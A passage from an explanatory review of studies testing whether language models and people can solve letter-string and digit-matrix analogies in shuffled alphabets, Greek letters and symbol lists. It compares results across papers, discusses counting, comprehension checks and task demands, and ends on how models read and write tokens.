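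The wordings also add some noise to the scores. Two of the five put square brackets around the strings, and Stevenson and colleagues thought this worked less well with the symbol list because brackets are symbols themselves. The main experiment used only the best wording, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in this test.

Sorting also changed the puzzles themselves. `@` is followed by `%` in the original list but by `^` in the sorted one, so puzzles with the same rules needed different strings or different answers. And the test compared only one sorted list with one unsorted list. To show that sorting was responsible, an experimenter would have to compare sorted lists with several random orders of the same symbols.

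If the effect is real, it may well be because the models had seen punctuation marks in this order before. Character tables list them by Unicode value, and so does a standard constant in Python. The sorted list is the same sequence with some marks left out, so its order would be partly familiar to a model, and even its role would be, since the marks had already appeared as members of an ordered list. The Unicode values are probably not the reason, because a language model receives tokens instead.

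This explanation would also account for Greek better than Unicode order does. The Greek letters may be in numerical order in Unicode, but the models received the letters' names, and sorting those names alphabetically would put delta before gamma. The models had learned the Greek names as a sequence of words.

To most eight-year-olds, `* @ % !` and `! # $ %` are equally arbitrary. Stevenson and her colleagues didn't give the sorted list to the children, but there is no reason to expect it would have helped them much. The two lists contain the same marks in the same role, so for a child they would be about equally far from the Latin alphabet, while for Claude the unsorted list seems to have been much farther than the sorted one.

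Stevenson and colleagues advise future experimenters to bear in mind that models generally benefit from sorted symbols. This benefit may come from an order that the model already knows, so an evaluator who wants a new alphabet has a reason to avoid sorting. The same reason applies to the order of the shifted number keys on an American keyboard, `! @ # $ %`, which many people would also recognise.

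### Does the misprinted list affect these comparisons?

The mismatch between the printed symbol list and the expected answers could, in principle, have produced the gains from sorting. If the models had received the list as printed, a solver that followed it perfectly would have matched the expected answers only on items 1 and 3, scoring 40%. Sorting the list and rewriting the answers would then have corrected the other three items, and that alone would have raised scores.

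This is unlikely, because GPT-4o got 60% with the original order in the sorting test, which it could hardly have done by following the printed list. Claude's 40% and Gemma's 4% don't rule it out by themselves, but the researchers presumably gave all four models the same list. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

The real list may also have been longer than twelve symbols. Stevenson and colleagues made four variants of each puzzle by shifting all its characters by one to four places. Even in the corrected order, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { = : )`, twelve symbols don't leave enough room to do that for every item. Item 1 uses symbols from the first place to the ninth, so it can move right by at most three. Item 2 runs from the third place to the twelfth, so it can only move left by one or two. Either the list continued after the closing bracket, or the researchers shifted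 some puzzles in another way. Anyone who repeats the experiment with twelve symbols may be using a shorter alphabet than the original, which would give both children and models fewer symbols to search.

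## Is the difficulty in the new symbols or in their new order?

Stevenson and colleagues' symbol list differs from the Latin alphabet in its symbols, their order and their role, so we can't tell from a low score which difference caused the difficulty. Some earlier experiments come closer to separating these differences. Two groups of researchers kept the Latin letters but changed their order. One of the groups also replaced the digits in a number puzzle with symbols, leaving out the problems in which order matters. These experiments tested OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, and the models answered without writing out any working.

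### The claim about GPT-3

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; journal version 2023) tested GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter-string analogies built from six rules. Four of the rules require solvers to know the order of the alphabet and supply a letter that isn't in the string.

| Rule | Example | Needs the order? | Needs a new letter? |
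|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | `a b c d → a b c d e` | Yes | Yes |
| Successor | `a b c d → a b c e` | Yes | Yes |
| Predecessor | `b c d e → a c d e` | Yes | Yes |
| Repair the sequence | `a b c w e → a b c d e` | Yes | Yes |
| Sort | `a d c b e → a b c d e` | Yes | No |
| Remove a repeated letter | `a b b c d → a b c d` | No | No |

GPT-3 did better than the students. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if students got half the problems right, we would expect GPT-3 to get about 64% right.

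In the simplest problems, the second string was another run of letters like the first, such as `i j k l`. Harder problems had one to three complications, which Webb and colleagues called generalisations. The second string might have doubled letters (`i i j j k k l l`), run backwards or consist of numbers. GPT-3 and the students both did worse as the number of complications increased.

A few problems replaced the letters with words. For example, if `a b c` changes to `a b d`, what does `cold cool warm` change to? GPT-3 did well on these, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had an abstract notion of succession that it could apply in different domains. But it had presumably learned from its training text that hot comes after warm, just as 5 comes after 4. None of the problems required GPT-3 to take a new order from the prompt.

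### A shuffled alphabet and a larger step

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems. They shuffled the Latin alphabet into an order that begins `x y l k w b f z t n j r q a` and printed it above each problem. They also moved the last letter forward two places instead of one. For example, `x y l k` changes to `x y l b`, so `t n j r` changes to `t n j a`.

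GPT-3 scored below 10% on the four rules that require a new letter. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on these problems as on the original ones. Taylor Webb, who saw GPT-3's results before Hodel and West tested any people, had expected the new problems to be much harder for people too. But the students had one advantage, an extra example problem that introduced the shuffled alphabet.

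Those very low scores reflect both the shuffled alphabet and the larger step, which lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most rules even in the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West's only test of a new order by itself used the shuffled alphabet with the usual step of one. In that test, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every rule except predecessor. They took this as evidence that it could process a shuffled alphabet, but it could still have lost up to 70% of its accuracy on some of those rules.

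GPT-3's accuracy fell least when the answer contained only letters from the question. Hodel and West report that it stayed close to the original level for removing a repeated letter and for sorting, and they suggest this was because the model didn't have to find another letter in the alphabet. Their results depend on one random order of the alphabet, which later studies reused.

### Moving two letters, or twenty

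Lewis and Mitchell varied how much of the alphabet's order they changed by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They made seven alphabets at each level, with 420 simple problems per level and another 420 in the ordinary alphabet. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people recruited online, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tried three prompts on the models, including one with the same instructions and solved example that people received, and used the prompt that worked best.

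When only two letters have moved, a solver can often ignore the new alphabet and still answer correctly. In the alphabet that exchanges b and u, for example, `a u c d` changes to `a u c e`, so `i j k l` changes to `i j k m`, just as it would in the ordinary alphabet. A good score with two moved letters is therefore weak evidence that a model used the new order.

The comprehension checks give more direct evidence, because Lewis and Mitchell scored the pairs with a moved letter separately. The first version of their study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), reports these results by alphabet. The table shows how often a model named the right neighbour when at least one letter of the pair had moved. The last row covers two lists of ten symbols.

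| Alphabet | Neighbouring pairs with a moved letter | GPT-3, next letter | GPT-3.5, letter before | GPT-4, letter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters moved | 16% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 5 letters moved | 35% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 10 letters moved | 63% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 20 letters moved | 94% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Symbols | – | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 had the most trouble with the alphabets closest to the usual one. It probably fell back on the order it knew when the list looked almost normal. In some wrong answers to the analogies, Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. A list of symbols has no familiar order to fall back on, which may be why GPT-3 did better on symbols than on moved letters. The samples are small, though, with 28 pairs in the first row and 18 in the last.

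### Analogies in shuffled letters and in symbols

On the analogies themselves, the models found symbols hardest. Lewis and Mitchell plot the accuracy for each alphabet but don't give the numbers. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from the ordinary alphabet to the symbols, while all three models did worse with the altered alphabets and worst with symbols.

| Solver | No complications | One | Two | Three |
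|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In this study, Stevenson and colleagues put the GPT models' accuracy on the ordinary alphabet at about 60%. If GPT-4 was near that figure, its average accuracy across the shuffled alphabets must have been a little over 40%.

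The averages mix the alphabets in different proportions for people and models. Symbol problems account for 14% of the people's answers in the first column but only 2% of the models'. In the second column, they account for more than a quarter of the people's answers and none of GPT-3's, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could give it those problems. Comparing the scores of people (0.36) and GPT-3 (0.33) in that column is unfair because only the people had to solve the symbol problems, which were the hardest.

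The symbol problems also used fewer rules. All 40 simple symbol problems required a successor or a predecessor, while the problems in shuffled letters covered all six rules, including the removal of repeated letters, which doesn't depend on order. Some of the extra drop on symbols could come from this difference. The 2024 version partly addresses this concern by plotting each rule separately, and the models still typically did worse in the altered alphabets. With only 40 answers, a model's score on symbols has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way.

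Scoring only the expected answer as correct probably lowered people's scores more than the models'. Of 184 wrong answers from people, 39% followed some other consistent rule, such as a literal one, compared with 22% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 6% of GPT-3's.

A journal published the full study as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025). The preprint's title had referred to "Large Language Models". The new title fits the evidence better because all three models came from one company.

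### When people fail too

Lewis and Mitchell made seven lists of 15 symbols for symbol problems with one complication. A solver might have to move the last pair of a doubled string to its successor, or work through a string in reverse order, while looking up every step in an unfamiliar list. People's accuracy fell sharply here too. Lewis and Mitchell called the scores "very low" and did not test symbol problems with two or three complications.

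A test this hard, which nearly everyone fails, is of little use for comparing people with models, because a solver with a weak grasp of the rule and one with none both score close to zero (a floor effect). The people who failed here came from the same pool as those who had done well on simple symbol problems. Their failure is better explained by the load of doing everything at once than by an inability to treat symbols as an alphabet. A model's failure could have the same explanation.

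Floor effects can also make a solver look robust. On problems with three complications, people and models scored about as badly in the ordinary alphabet as in the shuffled ones. The models seldom solved these problems even in the ordinary alphabet, so their scores barely changed, and an evaluator who looked only at that change might wrongly conclude that they had transferred the rule perfectly. A new alphabet is informative only if solvers do reasonably well in the old one and at least some people can still manage the new one.

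### Digit matrices

Webb and colleagues had also tested GPT-3 on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell missing, and it beat students on these as well. A replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) with the same main title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the digit-matrix result with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

Some of these puzzles can be solved without knowing the order of the symbols. If the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, the solver only has to notice that 5 is missing from the last row. The puzzle works just as well with `!`, `&` and `%` in place of 2, 5 and 6. In a progression puzzle, the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The answer is 6, but the solver has to know the order of the symbols to find it.

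Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols and left out the progressions because the symbols had no order. In a separate test, they kept the digits but put the blank in a random cell. They gave the puzzles to 301 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Solver | Digits | Symbols | Digits, blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.715 | 0.704 | 0.771 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.477 |

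New symbols cost each group between one and three percentage points, and both models stayed ahead of the people.

Judging by the numbers of answers, the digit average seems to include progression problems that the symbol average leaves out. Progressions are harder, so leaving them out would raise the symbol average and could hide a small drop in scores caused by the new symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also plot results for a more closely matched set of problems, and symbols again made little difference there. The exceptions were that people scored lower on puzzles with three rules, and the models scored slightly lower on logic puzzles, in which one row or column combines the contents of the others.

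Progressions were hard for GPT-3 even with ordinary digits. Webb and colleagues found that, in puzzles with two rules, including a progression multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41 for students and by 0.07 for GPT-3. The model was therefore especially weak on a rule that depends on order, although it must have seen the digits in order many times.

Moving the blank lowered the models' scores far more than changing the symbols did. Both models dropped 33 points even though the digits and their order stayed the same, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-4 could state where the blank was in all nine positions, so it had not missed it. A model that predicts the next token only has to continue the grid when the blank is in the last cell, but it must also use what comes after the blank when the blank is in the middle. A model can evidently fail on an altered puzzle for reasons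 unrelated to symbols or alphabets.

### Same or different, before or after

The simplest reading of these results is that new symbols reduce performance only slightly when a rule depends only on which symbols are the same and which are different, but much more when it depends on an order that the solver has to take from the prompt. Similarly, in artificial grammar learning studies, people transferred patterns of repetition to new letters more readily than patterns of sequence.

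But digit matrices and letter strings differ in other ways. A matrix contains two complete rows from which to infer the rule, while a letter-string problem has one solved example. Hodel and West's results avoid this problem because they come from letter strings alone. In the shuffled alphabet, GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter but could hardly ever find the letter two places later. Their letters were familiar, however. Lewis and Mitchell could have shown whether new symbols are harmless in letter strings too by including the removal of repeated symbols among their simple symbol problems.

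Trouble reading or writing the symbols is an unlikely explanation, at least for GPT-4. The model named the neighbours of symbols without error in the comprehension checks and solved 79% of the matrices that contained symbols. Interference from the usual alphabet can explain some of the errors with shuffled letters, but it would make symbols easier than shuffled letters, and the symbol analogies were harder. The length of the list can't explain this either, since ten symbols take less searching than 26 letters. Webb and his co-authors replied that the models' poor counting explains at least part of the drop, which would mean that the models have trouble using the order rather than seeing the analogy.

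Hodel and West themselves suggest a more serious alternative explanation, that the models struggled to retrieve a symbol that the question didn't contain. In the matrices without progressions, the missing symbol nearly always appears elsewhere in the grid, so a model can copy it, but a successor usually has to come from the list. Most of the evidence fits this explanation and the one about order equally well.

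Sorting can separate the two, because it requires the new order but no letter that isn't already in the question. Hodel and West are inconsistent about how GPT-3 did on it. They name sorting as one of the two rules on which GPT-3 held up, but the caption to their graph of its scores gives removing a repeated letter as the only exception. The evidence from newer models is clearer. Long and colleagues used the same six rules in their shuffled-alphabet test. When the letters were two places apart, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76% of the problems overall but only 30% of the sorting problems, its worst result. An unfamiliar order can therefore be hard to use even when the question contains every letter of the answer.

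Fetching a new symbol from the prompt can still be hard. In the same test, Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the problems overall but repaired only 3% of the broken sequences, a task that requires both finding the wrong letter and supplying the right one. An evaluator could isolate fetching by replacing the ordered list with a list of pairs, such as `*` with `#` and `@` with `!`, and asking the model to swap the last symbol for its partner. The model would then have to fetch a new symbol without using any order.

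GPT-5.4 had little trouble with either requirement. It solved 97% of the problems with the larger step, and its lowest score on any rule was 93%, for extending a sequence. Long and colleagues cite an average human score of 51.5% from earlier work for this step size. They used only Latin letters in a single shuffled order, so they did not test whether GPT-5.4 would do as well with an invented list of symbols.

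## Do low scores show failed analogy or a failed supporting step?

Solving a puzzle in a new alphabet requires identifying the analogy, finding symbols in the list and counting how far apart they are. Finding and counting are supporting steps, meaning operations that the puzzle requires besides the ability under test. A model that identifies the analogy but miscounts gives a wrong answer, and the score alone doesn't show whether the analogy or a supporting step failed.

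Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that GPT models did badly with shuffled alphabets because they could not count reliably, even though they could reason by analogy. Stevenson and colleagues tested some of the supporting steps separately and found that these steps explained only part of the drop in scores.

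### What a shuffled alphabet adds to a puzzle

Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet begins `x y l k w b f z t n j r q a`. If `x y l k` changes to `x y l b`, what does `t n j r` change to? One way to reach the answer, `t n j a`, is as follows:

1. Notice that only the last letter has changed, from k to b.
2. Find k in fourth place and b in sixth, which means the letter has moved forward two places.
3. Decide to make the same change to the last letter of `t n j r`.
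4. Find r in twelfth place, count forward two places and write a.

The noticing and deciding are the analogy, and the rest is searching and counting. Replacing each letter with its place in the list removes the searching. The puzzle becomes `1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 6`, and the answer is `9 10 11 12 → 9 10 11 14`. This version is much easier for people and probably for models too.

### GPT-4 with and without code

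Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone and a version that could write and run code, which let it count with a program. They used Hodel and West's alphabet and the six rules from their own earlier study. They also gave 99 people problems with a step of one place and 97 other people problems with a step of two. Each person solved six problems, one for each rule.

GPT-4 alone did far worse than the people. With code, it did about as well as they did, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.92). Nobody told the model to use code or mentioned that the letters' positions in the list mattered. It wrote programs to find those positions and worked out the analogy itself.

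The first version of the study, a preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) with the same title, didn't show that code was responsible. The researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, but let the version with code write at any length. It usually reasoned at length before answering, so the writing, rather than the code, could have helped. They also read its responses by hand and asked again whenever it refused to choose an answer. Because this took time, they gave it only 120 problems, against 600 for plain GPT-4. The margin of error for a score from 120 problems is up to nine percentage points either way.

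In the published version, Webb and colleagues addressed the main objection by adding a condition in which GPT-4 could reason in writing but had no code. GPT-4 did better in this condition than when it gave only the answer, but clearly worse than people and worse than GPT-4 with code. In another test, they told the version with code not to use it, and its accuracy was 22.5%, almost the same as plain GPT-4's 21.7%. Code therefore raised accuracy more than written reasoning alone did. The 22.5% is a little puzzling, though, because if the model could still reason in writing, it should have gained something, as GPT-4 did in the written-reasoning condition.

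GPT-4's mistakes also became more like people's. With code, 38% of its wrong answers followed some other valid rule, such as a literal one. The share was 22% for GPT-4 without code and 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The two teams used different problems, so this comparison is rough.

### Can counting explain the errors?

To test counting more directly, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The model was right only 10.8% of the time. The letters were at most two places apart, in either direction, so someone who knew that range could have done better by guessing.

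This need not conflict with Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, in which an earlier version of GPT-4 named the letter before a given one almost perfectly, even in heavily shuffled alphabets. A model can name a neighbour by finding the letter in the list and copying the one next to it. It can't copy the distance between two letters from the list, so it has to compare their positions.

A puzzle with a step of one therefore needs no counting once the solver knows that the answer is the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles all used a step of one, yet GPT-4 did worse on them with shuffled alphabets and worst with symbols. Poor counting could explain these errors only if it prevented the model from recognising that the two letters in the example were neighbours. The 10.8% figure makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened in those puzzles.

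The 2024 preprint also reports that GPT-4 did much worse with a step of two than with a step of one, as the counting explanation predicts. People did worse too. GPT-4 with code had a smaller drop that could have been due to chance, though 60 problems at each step size may have been too few to detect a real drop.

### Checking whether a model understood the new conditions

Evaluators can also test a supporting step by asking about it separately. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as addition in base 9. A model might fail because it can't add in base 9, or because it ignored the instruction and added in base 10. To tell these two causes apart, they also asked simpler questions, which they called counterfactual comprehension checks.

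They describe a task as a function, *f*, whose output depends on both the input and the conditions. A comprehension check uses a simpler function, *g*, under the same conditions and with the same description of them in the prompt. It has to have different answers under the usual and the new conditions, or a model could pass without noticing the change. In base 9, which has no digit 9, this works as follows:

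| | Question | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, *f* | What is 27 + 36? | 63 | 64 |
| Check, *g* | What number comes after 18? | 19 | 20 |

In base 9, 7 + 6 makes one nine and four units, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. A model that answers 19 to the second question has probably counted in base 10, while an answer of 20 shows that it has at least treated 8 as the largest digit.

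Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums and 200 checks in each base. They posed the sums with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step."

| Base | Checks | Sums, plain prompt | Sums, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% |
| 16 | 100% | 63.0% | 74.0% |

GPT-4 got fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums right with the plain prompt. It usually gave the correct next number in base 9, so it had not simply ignored the base.

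Half of the checks asked for the number after one that ended in 0, which the researchers included to catch models that carried when they shouldn't. The answer to these questions is the same in every base, so a model that ignored base 9 would still score 50%. Two weaker models, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, scored 47.5% and 53.5%, so they may not have understood base 9 at all. GPT-4's 90% means it got at least 80% of the harder half right.

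The published prompt for the checks also included an instruction to count a few preceding numbers and continue the sequence. The prompt for the sums did not. A model could pass the check by following this instruction and still be unable to carry in a sum.

Passing the check also doesn't mean that the model can do every step of the main task. Counting up by one is easier than adding 7 and 6, and errors accumulate over several steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get only about half of three-step sums right. GPT-4 scored half that with the plain prompt, so either the steps of addition were harder than those in the check or the model had trouble combining them.

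Adding 16 solved sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. The original score had underestimated what the model could do, even though the model had passed the check and reasoned step by step.

### Finding neighbours in Greek and in the symbol list

Stevenson and colleagues used a similar check to find out why their models did badly in new alphabets. They showed the models the alphabet and asked which symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. The question stated the relation in words, so the models had no analogy to solve. All four models did better when the symbol was one place away than when it was two. The table compares these results with the analogy scores from the main experiment.

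| Model | Finding symbols one or two places away | Analogies in Latin, Greek and symbols | Could trouble finding symbols explain the drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Good in all three alphabets | 0.68, 0.62, 0.46 | Probably not |
| GPT-4o | Good in Latin and Greek | 0.85, 0.63, 0.48 | Not in Greek |
| Llama-3.1 405B | Good in Latin and Greek, poor with symbols | 0.79, 0.74, 0.27 | Yes, for symbols |
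| Gemma-2 27B | Worse in Greek than with symbols | 0.60, 0.39, 0.14 | Not why symbols were hardest |

The cause of low scores may differ from model to model. Llama's trouble with symbols looks like a failed supporting step, since it couldn't reliably find the symbols even without an analogy. Claude's trouble doesn't look like a failed supporting step, because it could find the symbols and still got more than half the symbol analogies wrong.

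These tests have only five questions for each relation, so a model that is right 60% of the time would still answer all five correctly about once in 13 attempts.

The researchers also compared these results with performance on the hardest analogies. Trouble finding symbols two places away could explain why the models did badly on item 3, which has a step of two. It doesn't explain why they did badly on item 5, which requires a predecessor, because they had little trouble naming predecessors when asked directly.

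### Testing one rule at a time

In a second test, Stevenson and colleagues kept the analogy format but used only one rule in each puzzle. The examples below are in Latin letters.

| Rule | Example | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| One place forward | `c → d` | `h → i` |
| Two places forward | `c → e` | `h → j` |
| One place back | `d → c` | `h → g` |
| Two places back | `e → c` | `h → f` |
| Repeat the last letter | `c d → c d d` | `h i → h i i` |
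| Repeat both letters | `c d → c c d d` | `h i → h h i i` |

The models could solve all six rules in the Latin alphabet. With the Greek alphabet and with symbols, they had no problem repeating letters but did worse on the rules that depend on order.

With symbols, all four had trouble with predecessors and with moving forward two places. Some could still move forward one place.

The models' success with repetition rules out several simple explanations for the low scores, because they must have been able to read and write the symbols, understand the form of the question and copy a change from an example. It also makes it less likely that the limit of 10 tokens cut off long Greek answers. Repeating both letters produces an answer of four Greek names, as long as any in the main experiment, and the models gave such answers correctly, presumably under the same limit.

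Claude could name the symbol before `%` when asked, but had trouble when an example showed one symbol changing to the one before it. The example may have been harder because Claude had to work out from the two symbols how far apart they were and in which direction. GPT-4 answered that kind of question correctly only 10.8% of the time. Stevenson and colleagues didn't ask it separately, so Claude may still have failed at this supporting step.

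Stevenson and colleagues instead blame the models' inflexible concept of an alphabet. They cite research on the internal workings of language models that found a consistent representation of some relations, such as "antonym", but not of "previous" or "next". A model without a general representation of "previous" might correctly place b before c and still be unable to apply the relation to a new list. This explanation involves more than miscounting, but it also predicts that models will have trouble saying how far apart two symbols are, so the existing results fit both explanations.

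An experimenter could help to separate these two explanations by printing a number beside each symbol, so that the list begins `1 * 2 @ 3 % 4 !`. The solver would no longer have to count, but would still have to see that the example moves a symbol back by one and do the same to another symbol. If scores recovered, counting was probably the problem. Unlike the test with code, this would give every solver, including children, the same help.

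### Is using a new order part of the ability?

Psychologists have long had a similar problem when testing children. A child may understand something but fail a test of it because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They informally define a task demand as a feature of a test that creates difficulties unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

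Removing such demands doesn't necessarily make a test more lenient. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Turning the same sums into word problems adds a separate demand, because the solver must also understand a story.

Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on digit matrices. In the first, the model had to write the missing digits. In the second, the researchers marked it correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other answers in a fixed set. The models generally did better with the second method, and the advantage tended to be greater for smaller models. Hu and Frank concluded that having to produce an answer can hide weaker models' abilities.

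Guessing could explain part of this pattern. A model that can't do the task gets almost no written answers right but sometimes picks the right one from a list by chance, so weak models gain from a list even if they have no hidden ability. But guessing can't explain another of the study's results. Hu and Frank also measured the probability that models assigned to the last word of a passage, either directly or after a question about which word came next. The question lowered the probability of the right word, again more for smaller models, and lucky guesses don't affect this measure.

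In an alphabet test, a solver choosing from a list would not have to write the answer but would still have to search the alphabet and count. For `@ % → @ ^` and `# ~ → ?`, the options might be `# {`, `# $` and the literal answer, `# ^`. The solver would still have to know that `{` is two places after `~` and `$` is not.

Whether counting is a supporting step depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Webb and colleagues want to measure the ability to see that two situations share a relation, and counting interferes with that measurement. Stevenson and colleagues want to know whether a solver can use a new list as an alphabet, which includes finding out what comes before and after each symbol. A program that finds these neighbours for the model does part of what they are testing.

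Webb and colleagues anticipate the objection that GPT-4 avoided the unfamiliar alphabet by turning the letters into familiar numbers. They reply that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without any hint. This is a good reply to the claim that the model was only imitating its training data, since it had to identify numbers as useful and then apply the result to the original letters, but it is a weaker reply to Stevenson and colleagues, who point out that children don't need code. The test with code shows that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles with a tool, but not how well it could use a new order without one.

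### Separating the rule from the answer inside a model

Experiments on the internals of small models show that a model can have the right rule and still give the wrong answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dog cup dog", in which the third word repeats the first. Earlier researchers had found three groups of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that handle such patterns. The first group turns the words into variables (A B A), the second predicts which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the word for that variable.

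Wessel gave Google's Gemma 2-2B unfinished patterns with no examples to show which rule to follow, and it followed the intended rule only 1% of the time. When she added a signal averaged from the model's internal activity on prompts with ten examples, the figure rose to 86%. When she also switched off nine of the attention heads that retrieve words, it fell to 13%. The model still had the signal for the rule but could seldom produce the right word, so from its answers alone it would have seemed not to know the rule.

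A single example may also be too little to bring out an ability that a small model has. Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one example, but 88% of the time when Wessel replaced the activity of the relevant heads with activity recorded from prompts with ten examples. Letter-string puzzles also usually give only one solved example.

Her main task required the model to copy a word already in the prompt and didn't involve an alphabet. She found a similar strengthening with more examples in letter-string analogies, but only in the ordinary alphabet. Her results show that a model can identify a rule but fail to retrieve its answer, but not that larger models failed with symbols for this reason.

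### What newer models can do

By 2026, some language models could solve shuffled-alphabet puzzles very well. Long and colleagues gave five models the puzzles from the code experiment, 600 at each step size. They varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering and used the default settings for the others. They don't mention giving any model a way to run code. The human score comes from the 97 people Webb and colleagues had tested with a step of two.

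| Solver | Step of one | Step of two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% | −1.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | −5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | −4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | −1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | −29.2 |
| People | – | 51.5% | – |

GPT-5.4 made five mistakes in 600 puzzles with a step of one, so whatever limited earlier models, whether counting or something else, was no longer much of an obstacle for it. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models they tested couldn't build a usable alphabet from a list in the prompt, but GPT-5.4 can, at least with Latin letters.

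At low effort, GPT-5.4 made 64 mistakes on the same puzzles (89.33% correct), compared with five when it reasoned more. Most of those 64 mistakes therefore can't have come from a lack of the necessary ability. Stevenson and colleagues' models had to answer at once.

A larger step makes the solver count further but leaves the rest of the rule much the same. Four of the models lost only two to five points when the step grew, so counting probably didn't cause most of their remaining mistakes. GLM-5.3 lost half its score, which is what we would expect if it counts badly. But a wider gap between letters may also make a pattern harder to recognise, and Long and colleagues didn't test counting separately.

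Scores differed widely between rules, which the averages don't show. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B repaired almost none of the broken sequences but averaged about 75% on the other five rules. Kimi-K3, which was right 85% of the time overall, repaired 48% of the sequences, and GLM-5.3 repaired 7%. Repairing a sequence might be harder than applying the other rules in any alphabet.

Long and colleagues didn't give the models the same puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so a low score doesn't show that the new alphabet caused the errors. A model might fail to repair `a b c w e` just as often.

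The human score is also a modest standard. The participants were ordinary people working online with at most ten minutes for the whole session, and answers based on other reasonable rules got no credit. A model that scores above 51.5% did better than these people under these conditions, but it may still have trouble with the new order.

All the puzzles used one shuffled alphabet, which was already public. There seems to be no published test of the 2026 models on Greek or on a symbol list like the one Stevenson and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 would probably do well on both, since it can work from an order given in the prompt. But its score with shuffled letters doesn't measure how much harder unfamiliar symbols would make the puzzles.

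## Can a model work with a symbol it has never seen?

A model learns to read and write each symbol from examples. If an evaluator builds an alphabet from symbols that appear nowhere in the model's training data, to guarantee that the alphabet is new, the model might fail the test no matter how well it understands the rule.

### How a model reads and writes a symbol

Suppose a model has to complete `~ $ → ?` with `~ {`. Writing the `{` takes five steps.

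1. Software splits the puzzle into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.
2. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding in a table with one row per token. A row holds 1,152 numbers in the 1B version of Gemma 3 and 5,376 in the 27B version.
3. The model's layers combine the embeddings of the whole text into an output vector, a list of the same length.
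4. The model compares the output vector with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher total makes the token more probable.
5. The model picks a token, usually the most probable one, and adds it to the text.

If φ is the output vector and W_y is the unembedding of token y, the probability of y is `exp(φ·W_y) / Σ_k exp(φ·W_k)`, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The toy example below has three tokens, vectors of two numbers each, and an output vector of (2, 1).

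| Token | Unembedding | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | (1, 0) | 2 | 72% |
| `$` | (0, 1) | 1 | 27% |
| `?` | (−1, 0) | −2 | 1% |

If `{` and `$` had the same unembedding, they would get the same probability for every possible output vector. The model could compute the right answer in its layers and still be equally likely to write either symbol.

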